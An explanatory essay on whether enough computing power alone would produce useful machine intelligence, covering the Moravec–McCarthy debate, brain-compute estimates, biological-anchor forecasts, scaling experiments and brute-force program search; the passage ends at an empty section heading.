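# Would enough computing power by itself produce useful intelligence?

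## The claim and the terms it uses

Since the 1970s, some artificial intelligence researchers have argued that intelligent machines will follow once computers are powerful enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, wrote that their arrival "is paced by the growth of computing power". Others have answered that power is of little use without the right software. The dispute matters for forecasting because the arrival of machine intelligence would be fairly predictable if it depended mainly on hardware. Engineers can track the price of a calculation each year and project it forward, but nobody can measure the ideas that are still missing.

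Suppose someone gave today's researchers a computer a trillion times faster than their current ones. What would they have the next morning, and what would they have after ten years?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) considers a version of this question. He imagines that every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, memory and bandwidth included, and that researchers have until the end of 2020 to use the extra computing power. He gave a 90 percent chance that they would produce "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and later lowered the figure to 80 percent. On his reading, Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model implied about 50 percent. These figures are judgments, and the descriptions of the projects behind them (a game-playing network the size of a human brain, a language model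 nearly a million times larger than those of 2020, and a replay of evolution in a simulated world) mostly cover how the systems would be built, leaving the reader to infer what they could do.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that enough computing power would produce intelligence can mean different things. One person might mean that intelligence would appear the morning after the computing power became available, while another might mean that it would appear within ten years.

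On the strict reading, computing power and the methods already known are enough, so researchers could run their existing programs at a vastly larger scale and have a useful intelligence by the next morning. It is evidence for this claim when an old method fails at a task for years and then succeeds after only the amount of computation changes. The evidence goes against the claim if a method stops improving before it does what people need, even though its computation keeps growing.

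Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, came close to running that test on language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens (word fragments, roughly 150 million words) and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation. The obvious way to use more computation on a fixed text is to repeat the text. Earlier work, summarized in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), found that about four passes over the same text work nearly as well as fresh text, and then the gains fade. Kim and colleagues found that under the standard recipe, too many passes or too large a model eventually makes the program fit the quirks of its training text and predict unseen text less well. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, did worse than one with 600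 million.

The team then raised weight decay, which discourages memorizing by keeping the parameters small, by a factor of 30 and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Prediction error now fell steadily as computation grew. They used a scaling law, a formula fitted to the measured errors, to estimate the error with infinite computation. The estimate was 3.43 with the stronger weight decay alone and 3.17 with averaging as well, compared with a best of 3.75 for the standard recipe. The standard recipe would have needed about five times as much text to reach 3.17.

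Infinite computing power would therefore help as much as having five times as much text. That is a real gain, but far short of a new kind of mind. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the limit is extrapolated from four model sizes. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a follow-up from 2026, gets more out of a fixed amount of text. In its best method, a model generates new text from each document, and training on this text alongside the originals helps as much as having up to 1.8 times as much data. The model that generates the text had learned from more than those 200 million tokens, so its additions bring in some outside knowledge. The original experiment also covers only one use of computation, learning from a fixed amount of text. The trillionfold machine could instead be used for search, simulation or longer reasoning, none of which depends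 on a supply of fresh text in the same way.

The Stanford experiment also shows how the strict reading overlaps with the discovery reading, on which abundant computing power makes the missing software easy to find. Weight decay and averaging are old techniques. Developers had often copied the weight-decay setting from earlier recipes, and Kim and colleagues found a better one by training many models with different settings, which abundant computing power allows. On the discovery reading, the computing power may produce little by the next morning but a great deal within ten years, because researchers can run in an afternoon the experiments that used to take a year, or can have a program do the searching. If the software still came late, far more hardware would exist by then than it needed, which forecasters call a hardware overhang.

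New methods support the discovery reading if they come out of extensive trial and error soon after the relevant experiments become affordable. The reading is weaker if computing power grows for years without anyone finding the idea, or if the decisive idea could have been tested on a much older machine.

The answer depends on how much computation "abundant" means. Kokotajlo points out that with no limit the answer is trivially yes, since a program could search for the right design, so he set a limit of 10^35 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 35 zeros) for a single project. To find a wholly unknown ingredient, he proposed rerunning evolution in simulation, which Cotra estimates would take about 10^41 operations. To stay within his limit, researchers would have to search a million times more efficiently than nature did, and he thought that breeding directly for intelligence might achieve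 this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. A trillion times that is still only 1/200 of Cotra's estimate.

The weak reading is that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. Few people dispute it, partly because both success and failure with a large computer are consistent with it. It becomes testable when someone names a task and the amount of computing power it requires, because a system that does the task with far less would count against the claim. Methods that went unused for years until machines were fast enough to run them support the claim, as do fast machines that achieved nothing because they lacked a method or data. Any amount that someone names also needs a date, because the same task may need much less computing power a year later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues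 (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year for frontier models.

### The terms, with sizes attached

Compute is the amount of calculation that a system uses or has available. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware, while a count of FLOP measures the total amount of calculation. The H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second at low precision, according to Epoch AI. A person doing one operation per second nonstop would need about 60 million years to do what the chip does in one second.

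An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A passenger jet is about two orders of magnitude faster than a person walking, and light is a little over eight orders of magnitude faster. The imaginary computer is twelve orders of magnitude faster than a real one.

Training compute is the computation developers use once to produce a model. Grok 4's training compute would take a single H100 GPU about 8,000 years at its full rated speed. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it works on a task. Answering one chatbot question takes little of it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the energy below what a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Total inference compute grows with the number of users and the time a model works on each problem.

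An algorithm is the procedure a computer follows, and in machine learning the word also covers the method used to train a model. Data is the material a model learns from; the 200 million tokens in the Stanford experiment would fill about 1,500 novels. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which give the same performance with less compute or better performance with the same compute. For example, averaging eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as using one. Kim and colleagues had the eight generate new text, trained a single small model on that text and the original, and kept 83 percent of the improvement from averaging with an eighth of the compute needed to run it.

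### From Moore's law to the clusters of 2026

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. The doubling time settled at around two years, and "Moore's law" is now used loosely for the falling price of computation. Moravec compared the power and cost of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. He estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s.

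That acceleration did not last. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, on Epoch AI's estimate, and in jumps: it barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Over a longer span the pace looks much the same. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers some 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times better value. (Moravec looked at general-purpose computers and Epoch AI at specialized chips, so the comparison with the 1990s is rough.)

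The quantity of computation has grown much faster than its price has fallen. The table gives the current rates, mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and how long each would take to produce the thought experiment's trillionfold increase. The last column is not a forecast, since none of these rates could hold for that long.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to a trillionfold increase | Source |
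|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 17 | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data center, since 2024 | 3.3× | 23 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 30 | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 69 | Epoch AI |
| Web text available for training | 1.03× | over 900 | Kim and colleagues |

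Training compute has grown faster than chip performance per dollar mainly because spending has risen. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar, that gives a little over fivefold annual growth in training compute. The older arguments about hardware concerned future machines that anyone could afford, but recent growth has come mainly from a few companies spending more. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

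Growth that depends on spending has to slow eventually, but forecasters have predicted the slowdown too early. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted early this decade that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of a landmark model of 2012, which means growth of a little over fivefold a year. CSET considered it almost certain that cost, chip supply and congestion between processors would end growth at that rate, yet training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. Chip sales show some sign of slowing. The computing capacity of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are too weak to be statistically significant.

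The physical result is a set of very large data centers. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 in September 2024, 300,000 in June 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million. At its rated speed, that site could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about two days. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the largest power capacity, about 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

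Chips also often fall short of their rated speed because memory and the links between chips slow them down. When Epoch AI accounted for both limits, it found that the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. No single developer controls all of this capacity. OpenAI's data centers hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, while chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025.

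### What counts as useful intelligence

Useful intelligence here means the ability to do tasks that people want done, to a standard they would accept. The definition does not require consciousness or any likeness to human thought. It also sets a lower bar than Kokotajlo's, because a program that prepares tax returns well enough for an accountant to sign them is useful but does not amount to a second industrial revolution.

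Nobody can directly measure whether a model does acceptable work across thousands of tasks, so researchers use substitutes. Often they measure prediction error as a stand-in for test scores, which are themselves a stand-in for acceptable work. Kim and colleagues tracked prediction error on unseen text and tried their models on three sets of test questions only at the end. Their best group of models beat the best model from the standard recipe by 9 percent on average. Models with lower error also had better scores, which supports the first substitution, but separate evidence is needed that better scores lead to work someone would accept.

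There are good reasons to doubt that benchmark scores always reflect usefulness. Benchmark designers need questions they can grade, so they favor short tasks with definite answers over tasks such as handling a difficult client. A model may also have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training data. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so scores may be a misleading guide to what a dollar buys in practice. An answer can earn full marks on a test but be useless to the person paying because it costs more than the job is worth.

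Combining many tests does not remove the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from several benchmarks into one number, and the highest score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. But the index does not measure how much work a model can do, and an employer could not tell from another 14-point rise which jobs to hand over.

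## The argument that powerful hardware will lead to intelligent machines

### Moravec and McCarthy in May 1976

In the 1970s Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing programs that worked out distances from pairs of camera images. His computer, a PDP-10 mainframe shared by many users, ran about a million instructions a second, which was too slow to do even this basic part of seeing in real time. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that the whole field was using machines about a million times too weak. He thought this explained much of the field's disappointing progress.

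Moravec began with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated each view it carries as a picture of a million points. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations on these pictures, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding area from each point, which makes edges stand out. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one operation, so Moravec assumed that it performs a thousand of them on every picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million points.

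Even with hand-tuned code, the PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million. A million points would take it 160 seconds. The visual system performs 1.6 million operations in that time, so it is 1.6 million times as fast. Moravec divided this by roughly ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. He therefore estimated that vision alone would require the power of about 100,000 PDP-10s.

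For the whole nervous system, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits of possible change per second. The PDP-10 scored between 8.5 and 27 million on the same measure, so the brain scored 1.5 to 5 million times higher, which he rounded to a million. But this measures how unpredictably a system can change, not whether the changes are useful, so a brain whose neurons fired at random would score as high as any other.

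Moravec also forecast the price of computing power. Electronics had become ten times cheaper every five years, and he expected the new microprocessors to make them a thousand times cheaper in ten. A machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 already cost about $1,000, so by 1986 a million dollars should buy the equivalent of a million of them. This was far too optimistic; in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec (1998) reported that machines of roughly that power still cost tens of millions of dollars.

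Hans Moravec thought that enough computing power would lead to intelligence. Octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved intelligence separately, so he reasoned that it could not be all that hard to build. Aircraft designers had needed a strong engine before they could usefully refine the wings, and he expected AI to need powerful computers first in the same way: "With enough power anything will fly." He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but were spending their time looking for ones that needed less computing power, which might not exist. Faster machines would also let them test competing designs, keep what worked and use the results to improve their tools for the next round.

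John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that there was no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. Both claims make sense if the field lacked the right ideas, since faster hardware would not supply them and a programmer who had them might not need it.

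McCarthy flatly denied that anyone knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and he used Moravec's own numbers to support this. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, would need nine hours. Anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single photograph.

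This is a strong argument against the strict reading, on which known methods need only a bigger machine, but a much weaker one against the discovery reading. Suppose a researcher has a thousand candidate programs to try on a hundred pictures each. At 160,000 seconds a picture, the PDP-10 would take about 500 years, while a machine a million times faster would take about four and a half hours. McCarthy partly granted this when he wrote that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include" the millionfold increase.

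### The argument in two premises

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, put the case into a form that is easier to test. They found versions of it in Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power greater than the brain's will be cheap.
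2. Once it is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

McCarthy's quarrel is with the second premise.

The two decades start only when the hardware becomes cheap. Moravec explained in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He did not foresee companies spending billions of dollars on a single system in the hope of selling its work to everyone. That spending has given researchers brain-scale hardware earlier than the price of a home computer would suggest.

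### Whether hardware has matched the brain

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his own forecasts had changed over thirty years.

| Period | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Basis | Machine he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | Switching in neurons and in circuits | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | The same | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
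| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | The retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer, by about 2030 |

In his 1998 book, Moravec uses the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. He says the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second. This figure is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of a thousand or so neurons, not for simulating neurons one by one.

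Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using chess hardware equivalent to about 3×10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate.

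Between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s, the estimate rose a hundredfold and the predicted date moved more than forty years later. The higher estimate explains only part of the delay. When performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as it has recently, a hundredfold increase in the estimate moves the date by about eleven years. Most of the delay came from assuming a household's budget instead of a national project's, and from prices falling more slowly than he had expected in 1976.

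Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The method he trusted most counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. According to his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which he expected to cover learning as well.

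Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the human brain at tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. He called these figures back-of-the-envelope and warned that the people willing to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, objecting that it does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adjusts to the light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up from these networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain, whereas scaling up from Moravec's figure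 gives 10^12 to 10^15. The networks may be inefficient, so their figures do not prove that the retina needs that much computation. Even though the retina is the best-understood part of the brain, estimates based on it span eight orders of magnitude.

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100, a graphics chip for data centers, cost about $10,000 and ran at up to 10^14 FLOP per second. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, is rated at about the same speed in 32-bit arithmetic and is faster at lower precision. So Moravec's last forecast, 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030, looks roughly on schedule. The card is also within Carlsmith's range, though at a tenth of his middle figure. An H100, at 2×10^15, exceeds the middle figure, and the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 total about 3×10^21, more than he thought a computer was likely to need. The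 first premise is therefore probably already true for a large company and about to become true for a household.

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The gaming card has 32 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of that. The speeds are not directly comparable either, because Moravec counted the instructions of a general-purpose computer, while a graphics chip reaches its rated speed only on large batches of similar arithmetic.

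Carlsmith used the analogy of a bridge to explain what it would mean for a computer to match the brain's computing power. Someone who wants to build a bridge across a river can count the bricks in an existing one. If it has 100,000, then 100,000 are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. The builder can't learn from the count how to design a bridge. In the same way, a computer that matches the brain has enough power for human-level intelligence if the right program exists, but nobody learns from the match what that program is or how long it will take to find.

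Producing a program can also take far more computing power than running it. Carlsmith gave the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, and its developers used about 10^19 to train it, a billion times as much. Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer and then copy the results into every machine, but the dates he predicted were for the robot's own computer, not for the supercomputers.

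### Whether software follows hardware

Moravec supported the second premise with the history of his own field. He reported that a computer running 1 million instructions a second could follow a white line, one running 10 million could track gray patches, and one running 100 million could follow a road. At 1 billion, a program could get a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and at 10 billion it could pick out objects in clutter. Each time researchers got faster machines, they soon wrote better programs. He blamed the slow progress before 1990 on AI researchers' computers, which had stayed at about 1 million instructions a second for thirty years.

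The pattern is real, but the weak reading also predicts it, since a researcher with a slow machine cannot show that a demanding program works. And his examples went no further than tasks that an insect can do.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought software had failed to keep up over the same decades. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers did not write much better software as their machines sped up. Programs had instead grown slower and more bloated. One reason was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", as Lanier put it, so a small error can stop a large program, and every new layer has to work with old code written for another purpose.

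Lanier also pointed out that problems grow as processors get faster. A problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve, so a faster computer with more data can end up slower. His laptop in 2000 was better in every respect than the one he had ten years earlier, but indexing his files for searching took all night instead of about an hour. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and the slowest part limited the whole system. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements.

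The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts resembled Moravec's, thought Lanier was mistaking an engineer's daily frustrations for a law. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that computers felt slow because users kept demanding more from them. In 1985 a speech recognition program cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words, while in 2001 one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. Software that landed airplanes was complex and worked reliably. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year.

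Those two rates support a good deal of Lanier's argument. Over thirty years programmers would become 32 times as productive, while processors would become a billion times as good for the price. The software for a mind would have to come from something other than ordinary programming, and Kurzweil said engineers would copy it from the brain. One researcher, Lloyd Watts, had already modeled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound, and his models helped a speech recognizer pick out one voice among others. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and predicted that brain-level hardware would cost $1,000 in 2020 and that the software would be ready around 2030.

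Developers got capable software by training it, rather than by ordinary programming or by copying the brain region by region. As Carlsmith noted, training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. Kurzweil came closer to this elsewhere in the same essay, where he remarked that self-organizing methods, including neural networks, can become more complex without becoming brittle.

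Lanier wrote that some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network on an ordinary computer and waiting for Moore's law to make it large enough to have an insight. He rejected this idea, arguing that in every known system the parts that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, can soon resist a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Language models are a counterexample, because within months training turns billions of random numbers into a program that can translate, write code and answer questions about law.

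His point about uneven bottlenecks has held up better. Training compute grows far faster than the stock of web text, and memory and the links between chips limit the performance of many processors. So the second premise now has a mechanism that its early defenders mostly lacked, but the mechanism also depends on text, memory and chip links, which do not get cheaper as fast as processors.

### Forecasting from the brain's compute

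If training produces the software, a forecaster can try to replace the guess of "two decades" with an estimate of how much computation training would take. Ajeya Cotra did this for Open Philanthropy in 2020, and *Biological Anchors* (Scott Alexander, 2022) describes her method. She took Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second and multiplied it by ten, assuming that engineers' designs would be less efficient than the brain. She then used scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train a neural network of that size.

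The amount of computation needed for training depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Training takes about 10^30 FLOP if feedback comes after a few minutes, 10^33 if it comes after a few hours, and 10^36 if it comes after a few years. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^33 FLOP would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips would lower the cost each year while budgets rose, and estimated the year in which budgets would first cover the cost.

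She also tried other starting points. Her lowest was 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain does during childhood and adolescence if it runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for roughly a billion seconds. Her highest was 10^41 FLOP, the computation in all of evolution. Weighing all the starting points, she gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The starting points span seventeen orders of magnitude, yet Alexander found that four of her six models gave dates within twenty years of 2050. When he changed several assumptions to ones he preferred, the median moved only to about 2065.

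Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Much of his case is written as a dialogue, which opens in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec announcing that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that we cannot work out from the amount of computing in a brain how much a machine of a different and still unknown design would need. Alexander illustrated the argument with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and calculates when shipyards will be able to build something that big.

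People have made such estimates for decades, and Yudkowsky expects them to keep failing. In Alexander's retelling, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before intelligent machines arrive, someone will publish another calculation from biology that puts them thirty years away. Cotra's side replied that the same method, applied with the information available in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050, rather than to a date that was always thirty years away.

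Carl Shulman defended forecasting from compute in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that progress in AI comes from compute, researchers' labor and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and labor by only a few, so he thought compute was the largest source of change and deserved the most attention. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, did not see how this argument could pass some obvious tests. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements into questions, compete with the language model GPT-3.

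Mark Xu replied in the same discussion that each method keeps improving over some range of compute, beyond which more compute adds little. In his view, new methods mostly extend that range, and researchers find them soon after the compute becomes available. If so, forecasters can project the trend without knowing what the future methods will be. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth curve would fit very different methods, and Xu had no proof that it would. Xu granted that the estimate of what transformative AI needs could be as misleading as one made in 1950 by counting watts.

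Several commenters also thought that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted the 1988 book, in which Moravec predicted that the computing power for a humanlike machine would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030. Christiano thought this put the forecast for AI itself somewhere between those dates, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo passed on another reader's claim that the book predicted human-level machines by 2028. When he skimmed it himself, he found a forecast of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years, and what seemed to be a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. Moravec's forecast had therefore not clearly failed by 2021, although it was so loose that it would be hard to prove wrong.

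Training runs since then allow a partial test. Grok 4's training used 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times Cotra's figure for a human childhood, and no training run of a tenth that size produced a machine that can do everything an adult can. Compute equal to a person's upbringing is therefore not enough with current methods. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's point that brains and machines may use compute very differently. Cotra expected this result and gave the childhood figure a weight of only 5 percent. Her next figure, 10^30, is still 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's training, and the anchors are little help in predicting what a system in between should be able to do.

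### Was McCarthy wrong?

Many people in the field now think that Moravec won the argument. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes changing his mind after a simple system beat the specialized computer vision networks he had spent months designing at Oxford. The simple system won in early 2021 because it used far more compute in training. He now believes in what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything", which he traces to Moravec's 1976 essay. He also saw skeptical colleagues change their minds during 2025 as they began using AI systems in their daily work. His experience is good evidence about vision, where scaling clearly worked, but it cannot show that scaling works everywhere. Even in 1976, Moravec had called raw power only "an essential ingredient".

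The writer Gwern Branwen also thinks Moravec has been vindicated, but wants to know how he got it right. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) was written for a journalist who had arranged an interview with him. One question is what the forecasts underweighted most: processing speed, memory bandwidth, training data, better algorithms, energy or companies' willingness to spend. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, suggested a revised list, which includes the question of whether McCarthy was simply wrong or "right about theory but wrong about scale".

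McCarthy has a strong case about the need for theory. A billion PDP-10s would run about 10^15 instructions a second, and a single H100 now has a rated speed of twice that, but nobody has produced human-level intelligence by running 1976 programs on one. The systems that write code and hold conversations today depend on later methods, such as the transformer, a network design from 2017. Moravec remembered McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The ideas that arrived were less like laws of physics than McCarthy seems to have expected, and researchers found many of them by experimenting on large machines, as Moravec had predicted.

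His claim that the computers of 1976 might be enough is harder to judge, because nobody has established the minimum computing power that intelligence requires. The claim is more plausible than it sounds for a narrow task. If we ignore its tiny memory, a PDP-10 performing a million operations a second could run ResNet-152 on one photograph in about three hours. But training the network first would have taken a PDP-10 about 300,000 years. The machine that Moravec wanted, a million times faster, could have done the training in about four months, given a large collection of labeled photographs, which nobody had in 1976.

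## What unlimited computation could do with methods already known

### Trying every program

On the strict reading, researchers could get a useful intelligence by running known methods on a big enough machine. With unlimited computation, one known method would solve a large class of problems. Someone writes a program that checks whether an answer is right, and the computer runs every possible program until one produces an answer that passes. Nobody has to understand the problem for this to work. For example, computers can check proofs mechanically, so a person who knew no mathematics could prove a theorem this way.

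Some programs run forever, and no computer can always determine in advance which ones. In the early 1970s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin found a schedule that avoids this problem. He recalls building on the work of Andrei Kolmogorov, who had measured the complexity of a piece of information by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Levin's search, as Marcus Hutter describes it in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) in its length. A program of l bits therefore gets 1/2^l of the time. If it needs t steps to produce an answer and check it, the search takes at most 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l does not grow with the size of the problem, so in theory the search is slower than the best program anyone could write only by a fixed factor,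 though in practice that factor is enormous.

Suppose the right program takes a million steps to run. If it is 40 bits long, the search takes about 10^18 steps, which an H100 would finish in nine minutes, counting each step as one operation. If it is 80 bits long, the same chip would need 19 million years, and a chip a trillion times faster would need ten minutes. A trillion is about 2^40, so a chip that much faster can find programs 40 bits longer, or five characters of text, in about the same time.

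Nobody knows how long the shortest intelligent program is. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. Even if only a millionth of that mattered for intelligence, trying every possibility would take about 10^1806 steps, and the trillionfold machine would reduce that to 10^1794.

Levin's search also needs a verifier, a quick and reliable way to check whether a proposed answer is right. Programmers have one when they can run code against a set of tests. For many useful tasks, the only check is a person's judgment. Someone who inspected one candidate tax return a minute, day and night, would get through about 500,000 in a year, enough to check the output of every 19-bit program. A faster computer would not help, because the search would be limited by how fast the person could inspect the returns.

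Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2^l. His program searches for a mathematical proof that some fast program solves the problem, while running the fastest program it has found so far. On large problems it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with a provable time limit, plus a fixed start-up time. But the start-up time doubles with every extra bit in the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it would exceed 10^300 steps. Hutter concedes that the constants are "tremendous" and that his method does not help with poorly specified problems.

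Experience can shorten the search more than hardware can. Someone who has solved similar problems can reuse parts of the old solutions, which leaves less of the program to find. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) proves that each bit of information the training data shares with the solution can at best halve the search time. Forty bits of relevant knowledge could therefore shorten the search as much as a trillionfold increase in computing power would.

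The two researchers, who work at Amazon's cloud division, also see a danger in abundant computing power. A system with a verifier and no time limit doesn't need to learn anything, because it can find every answer by brute force. They call such a system a savant. Its test scores keep rising, but it gains no insight it can apply to the next problem. Their results assume a verifier, and they acknowledge that most real problems also require learning what counts as success.

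### Acting in an unknown world

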